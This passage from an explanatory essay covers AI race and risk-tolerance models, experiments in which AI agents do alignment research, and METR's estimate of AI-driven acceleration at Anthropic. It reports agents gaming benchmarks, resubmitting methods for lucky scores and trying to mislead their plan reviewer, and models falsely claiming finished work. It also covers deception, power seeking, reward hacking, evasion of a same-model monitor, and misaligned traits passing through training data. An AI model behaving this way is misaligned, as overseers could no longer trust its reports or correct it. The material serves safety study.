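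### Cutting corners to win

Conitzer's players can only start or hold back, but a developer can also go ahead carelessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

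A team with capability 1.5 and safety level 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety level 0.4, which scores 0.8 and then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value of a rival's success depends on enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

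| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, as expected. More surprisingly, knowing every team's capability can also increase it. A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, picks a level of caution that makes sense on average. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close the next team is and has to cut its safety until that team no longer gains by taking even more risk. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead in capability keeps a safety level of only 0.3.

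But extra teams make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing not to race to the bottom, but the teams in their model cannot refuse to race, make agreements or see how careful the others are. Their result about knowledge concerns only knowledge of capability, so it is a poor argument against inspections. A team that could see its rival taking precautions could take more of its own. The result is a better argument for being careful about who gets information about capability. If companies had to report their generation times, as Ord suggests, it might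 be safer for the reports to go to a regulator than to competitors.

### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. His analysis leaves out rivals.

In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1%. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. AI adds 10%, so society should use it. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12% and society should not start at all, yet no expert could reliably tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk.

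As people get richer, they value life more relative to further growth, so at some point they should stop. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

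If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction a year and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

In Jones's fuller model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

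| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth would justify little risk because, with a coefficient of 2, life today is worth 6 on the model's scale and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Swapping a certain 6 for a risky 7 makes sense only if the risk is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

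Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. In the last two columns people live 200 years on average instead of 100, which compensates for a risk of dying early. So unless risk aversion is very low, the case for accepting a risk of more than a few per cent depends almost entirely on medicine. It also depends on Jones's comparison of AI with a world in which the death rate never improves. If slower or weaker AI could halve the death rate with little danger, as Carlsmith's other routes might, the further benefit of superintelligence would again be mainly wealth, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few per cent.

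Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety work, and that it may be best to delay until the risk has stopped falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a pause to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from the prospect of longer life. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching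 gives a longer expected life at any risk of extinction below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some will die in the meantime. Waiting makes sense as long as a year of research saves more expected life than is lost to deaths that year. Bostrom calculates the best wait for different starting risks. The last column, derived from his formula, shows the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch.

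| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The waits look moderate, but the risks in the last column are high. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the model's optimal policy is to launch while the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five.

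Bostrom's refinements change this less than one might expect. He adds a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and a diminishing value of extra years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, these together lengthen the wait from 8 months to about 13.

He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Once developers have a system capable enough to launch, researchers can study it and use it to help them, so he expects safety to improve very fast for a few months and then fairly fast for about a year. A pause at that point achieves far more than an earlier one. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then waiting before using it, often for months or a few years.

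Bostrom's advice depends on a burst of safety progress that he assumes and nobody has observed. It also requires a clear gap between having the system and launching it. In an intelligence explosion, a system that developers are still studying may already be designing its successor, so the pause would have to cover the system's own research as well as its public release.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into the military, chips might pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or a temporary pause might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

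### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped found longtermism, the view that decisions made now should give heavy weight to future generations. Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, but wanted to work out what follows from it. He has left the analysis of future generations' interests to later work.

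The best time to launch depends enormously on whose interests count. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else ends humanity in the meantime, which is much smaller than the rate at which individuals die. Under a rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), humanity should wait as long as safety research removes risk faster than other dangers add it. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers add 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), humanity should wait about 29 years and launch at a risk of about 0.9%. For the interests of people alive today, the answer was to wait 8 months and launch at a risk of 19%. If the other dangers amount to 1% a year, humanity's wait shrinks to about 8 years.

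In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than years of good life: they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. Another commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and a model in which extinction is no worse than the deaths of those now living will justify more risk than most people would accept.

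Jones's model has a similar gap. A 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, although humanity can recover from losing 10% of its people but not from extinction. Jones notes that many people would treat extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

Caring about the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives future people more weight and AI brings only infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. The 91% figure is unreliable because it comes from a discount rate chosen to make the long-lived future almost infinitely valuable. It also assumes that nobody could get the longer lives later by a safer route.

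Other commenters pointed out that AI could do something worse than kill everyone, such as help a few people dominate the rest forever. Bostrom's calculation leaves out such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk even for people who care only about themselves.

### When nobody knows the risk

All of these models assume the risk is a known number, and Conitzer worries that even his example of a flammable house makes the danger sound too familiar.

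Uncertainty about the risk is often a reason to wait, if waiting brings information. Suppose society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, and the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The average is 10.5%, so society should not start. If research could reveal which figure is right, society could go ahead at 1% and hold off at 20%, but it loses that option if it starts immediately.

Bostrom models a weak version of this, in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four tests in five, so the tests mainly catch the very worst systems, but they still help. In one scenario they delay the average launch by a year and a half and cut the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they bring the average launch forward by two years and raise the risk slightly. He concludes that developers need a policy on what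 evidence would justify a launch, rather than a date fixed in advance.

Such a policy is useful only if developers can follow it. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. When the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after reaching the capability is about a year or longer in seven of his eight scenarios. A leader that waited that long would be overtaken unless its rivals waited too.

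## Experiments on automated alignment research

In advising a late pause, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up sharply once capable AI can help with it. Since 2023, several groups have tested parts of that assumption. AI agents now do well on alignment problems where results can be scored reliably. They have done badly on open-ended research, and it is uncertain whether the alignment they produce would last through further training.

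### Weak teachers and strong students

Anyone who supervises a superintelligence will be less capable than the system they supervise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI with two AI models, using the weaker one in place of the human:

1. They trained a weak model on a task and had it label new examples, so the labels contained its mistakes.
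2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They compared the result with what the strong model could do after training on correct labels.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered half of the gap.

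The strong models consistently did better than their teachers, so they had not just copied the teachers' mistakes. When an extra training term encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, training it on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher brought it close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. That is far above the teacher but still below what GPT-4 could do. The set-up also somewhat favored the method. GPT-4 had read a lot of human writing about such tasks, so the weak labels may only have brought out answers it already had, whereas there is no comparable body of superhuman writing for a model to learn from.

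A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the limits mainly to the weak supervisor and the training objective. A strong model that trains too long on weak labels starts to learn its supervisor's mistakes as well.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced agents that work on weak-to-strong training by themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that these agents outperformed human researchers. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human help.

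### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the largest test of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth because the user believes something else |
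| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
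| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. In each round an agent chose a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent never saw the test questions. The rules also forbade copying answers from a stronger model, so that any improvement had to come from the method.

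Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, training was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of its gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gets about 43% overall, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% gets zero. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

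According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues checked whether the methods did more than raise scores on particular tests. They hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original target, and helped in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to bring out bad behaviour. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

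This is good evidence that agents can reduce failures that people have already described and learned to measure. The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

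Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again while the humans submitted once. Feedback could have helped the humans a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 points (an illustrative value), the top one would look about 8 points better than it was.

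On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found no real difference, so on these problems the agents didn't need a human idea to start from. But these problems have a large literature, and the agents mostly stayed within it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a published technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If a failure first appeared during an intelligence explosion, agents would have no literature on it to draw from.

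### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In another trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Of the experiments in these studies, this came closest to bootstrapping, the plan to have each generation of AI align the next. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on all ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

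The step up was small, since the two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of general capability. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment, so Sonnet 5 did not start from scratch. Sonnet 5 used Petri's audits as its target, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent check, so the 65% may partly reflect skill at passing those audits.

The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to cover much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues say their result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment.

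After the main experiments, a monitor checked 1,601 attempts and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three for its failure.

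The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so the 2.4% includes only what Opus 4.8 recognises as cheating. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to write down its intentions while it reasons, but says this may not be true of future models.

### Alignment work without a reliable score

Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because benchmarks exist for them, which makes the work comparatively safe to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) addresses the rest of alignment research. It argues that the plan could fail catastrophically even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

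They call a task "fuzzy" if there are no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically wrong, and alignment research depends on several of these:

- Someone has to judge what a test result implies about behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out.
- Someone has to combine many results into one estimate of whether the next system is safe, allowing for what those results have in common.
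- Someone has to decide which lines of research deserve the effort.

The second task is easy to get badly wrong. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the next system is honest as if it is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the odds start even, ten independent results reduce the chance of a hidden goal to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may provide little more evidence than one result, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Treating them as independent would then make the conclusion dangerously overconfident, even if every paper's result were correct.

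Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research for several reasons. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and they can produce far more work than people have time to review. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't looking for, such as naming a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what is going on. Eventually, the arguments for a system's safety may be too difficult for people to follow.

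In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, the first sign of one might be that a developer has released a dangerous system.

The paper's weak point is that it has few measurements. It cites findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, so the figures don't measure how many get past reviewers. Nobody has yet compared the rate of undetected errors in AI and human alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to start. Researchers could give agents problems that experts can judge but laypeople can't, or have one team hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them with AI help.

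### When the authors grade the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work without a score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference. One paper, about the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. The other is about detecting when a model's data have changed.

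Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas.

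The two agents then showed poor judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers kept finding serious problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already chosen their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to repeat the work with newer models, so the result may soon be out of date.

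Chen's main experiments also used Opus 4.8, which outdid experienced researchers there but could not write an acceptable paper here. The tasks differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that Chen's agents could always see from a score whether an idea had worked. Much of the difficulty in research is deciding what would count as success, and people had already done that in Chen's study.

In Kirgis's study, the agents didn't hide bad results, and their failures were immediately obvious to experts who had spent months on the questions. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors from better agents, whose papers would look convincing.

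### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An AI system that helps build its successor may produce some of the successor's training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that model-generated data can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even when the data seems unrelated to that trait. They named this subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. In the original study, a tendency towards misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student.

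Researchers filter references to the trait out of the data and train a second student on data from a teacher without the trait, to isolate the trait's effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text and still found strong transfer for two of five animal preferences, weak transfer for two, and none for the fifth. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about New York City or Stalin can pass between different model families through normal-looking text, but only under some conditions.

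It is less clear how much this matters for real successors. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk to a company that retrains the whole model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests the limits of the original claim, but only in small open models, because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service that the first study used. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) repeats the transfer through successive generations of models, which is closer to what would happen in an intelligence explosion. It also notes that the teacher in most of this research gets its trait from a prompt or a temporary adjustment, whereas a misaligned AI would have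 acquired the trait in training.

Still, the effect means that reading a successor's training data, or having another AI read it, may not reveal what the successor will learn, so developers would have to test the successor itself.

### Safety training that wears off

Models can also lose good traits during later training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that open models that had gone through safety training became considerably less safe after further training to reason about maths or programming, even though the new material was harmless. Including a small amount of safety data in the reasoning training largely prevented this, with little or no loss of reasoning ability.

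When reasoning training makes a model less safe, repairing the damage afterwards may be harder than preventing it. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training restored safety in models that had already learned to reason, but made them worse at reasoning. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by adding a penalty to the reasoning training. This evidence comes from open models of modest size, and a leading company may handle the problem better. Still, it gives developers a reason to repeat their safety tests after every round of training, including rounds not aimed at safety.

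It also matters for the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes survive long training on other tasks, and a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion would go through a lot of that training.

### Irving's doubts about the step past human level

Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, left his post as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute to co-found a research organisation called Resolution. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the leading companies plan to train a model to have a good character, have models help supervise one another as they get stronger, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but says nobody has a strong argument that it will.

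Irving's main reason is that all the evidence comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. People can usually tell whether these models' work is good, but they can't do so for models above human level, and models increasingly supply the feedback that trains the next ones. Irving expects a "phase shift" at that point and sees no way to tell from current data which way it will go. He remembers a model at DeepMind that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. After his team taught it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems.

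That was around 2022, and more capable models may generalise better. Irving partly accepts this but wouldn't rely on it. He says that he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, disagreed about this in about 2018, when Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew.

Irving also describes an experiment that makes AI supervision of AI look harder. Two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. The dishonest debater could win by giving a false argument so long and tangled that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe it. Two AI systems could produce the same stalemate, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

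### What remains untested

None of these studies follows a chain in which one AI system aligns a second, which then aligns a third. Sonnet 5 took a single step, and people chose the goals and checked the result. No one has yet measured the risk per generation, on which bootstrapping depends.

The studies of automated researchers also used agents that weren't trying hard to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with how it is graded or choose which runs to report.

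No one has tested supervision of a system that is better than people at everything relevant, because no such system exists. Having laypeople supervise an AI on problems that only experts understand is a reasonable substitute, but the experimenters can still ask an expert for the correct answer.

It is also unknown whether automated alignment research can keep pace with the rest of AI research. Chen's agents could make about 150 attempts in two days because each training run took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents in parallel would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. In a fast intelligence explosion, several new generations of AI could arrive in that time.

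## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Outsiders have had to rely on AI companies for nearly everything they know about how much AI speeds up AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the information companies release as patchy, voluntary and too limited to measure or forecast the trend. In 2026 one company let an outside group look at its internal data but kept most of the best evidence from being published.

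### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work its staff did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

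METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

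| What METR calculated or judged | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A confidence interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. The last row is therefore a judgement, and METR's team did not fully agree on it. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

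METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. Improvements get harder to find, and much of AI progress has depended on growing compute, so a company would need a remarkable increase in something else to double its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR was not looking to confirm a large speed-up, though it could still be wrong.

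Much of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training one such model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration figure of 1.7 times, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

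### How much of it is due to AI

METR says it is confident that a faster increase in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. A steady increase could not explain it either. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025 (an invented figure), compute would have helped equally in both periods.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by October 2026, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

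For now, the AI mostly helps people instead of replacing them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says many of METR's conclusions match his own, including, in his words, that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In the terms of Conitzer's working group, Anthropic is still at the stage where AI takes over some steps and people do the others.

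### Why a 12-fold gain in productivity is not a 12-fold acceleration

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

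In May, METR (2026) had already questioned such surveys in its review of an earlier risk report from Anthropic. It objected to the size of the staff survey, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In a separate survey by METR (2026) that month, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both figures are self-reports, so even the lower one may be too high.

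Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. If half of someone's job is writing code, and AI makes that half 12 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Another slow step can then limit the company's pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

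People can also rearrange their work to take advantage of cheap code, for example by writing a quick program where they would once have reasoned on paper. In July, METR (2026) estimated what this might be worth if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code:

1. In the simplest formula, a researcher's productivity rises by the increase in code raised to the share of time spent on it, which is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.
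2. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.
3. If AI simply writes longer programs to do the same job, eight times as much code is worth less than it seems, and the gain falls further.

The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true gain could also be higher. But it shows how a very large increase in output can be consistent with Anthropic's models improving only about twice as fast.

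### Rising spending on experiments

METR ruled out a faster increase in the compute that trains the final models. Researchers also use compute to test ideas, and Karthik Tadepalli thinks this explains a large part of the acceleration (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026). He argues that if AI lets researchers come up with ideas and write experiments faster, the company has an incentive to buy more chips, because the ideas are worth little without enough chips to test them.

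He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes human and AI work, and compute is what the company uses for research. With compute fixed, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. Doubling both labour and compute would also double it.

By Tadepalli's accounting, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. As a rough illustration, if labour and compute had grown in proportion, labour's share of the credit would be 55% under these exponents, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

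AI may be partly responsible for the extra chips, though. If Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI deserves some of the credit for the chips' contribution to research. But Anthropic might have bought them anyway because its revenue was growing. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that this revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic's research compute grew, and why.

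The dispute matters for policy even if nobody settles how much each factor contributes. If much of the acceleration comes from research compute, governments could slow it by limiting that compute, as Tadepalli suggests. They would not have to stop researchers from using AI.

### Easy tasks and a slow baseline

The index favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade automatically. Developers can most easily train models on these tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since about the time that models trained to reason at length arrived. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training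 has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

This weakness matters because research is often messy. Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering for a research paper but showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue. An index of well-specified tasks could start growing twice as fast even if that judgement improved little. METR also notes that the index may understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world abilities.

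The baseline may be wrong too. METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a slow start makes any later rate look fast. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 8 points a year while the industry gained 12, and Anthropic now gains 16. It has doubled its own pace, but is only a third faster than the industry used to be. (The points are made up.)

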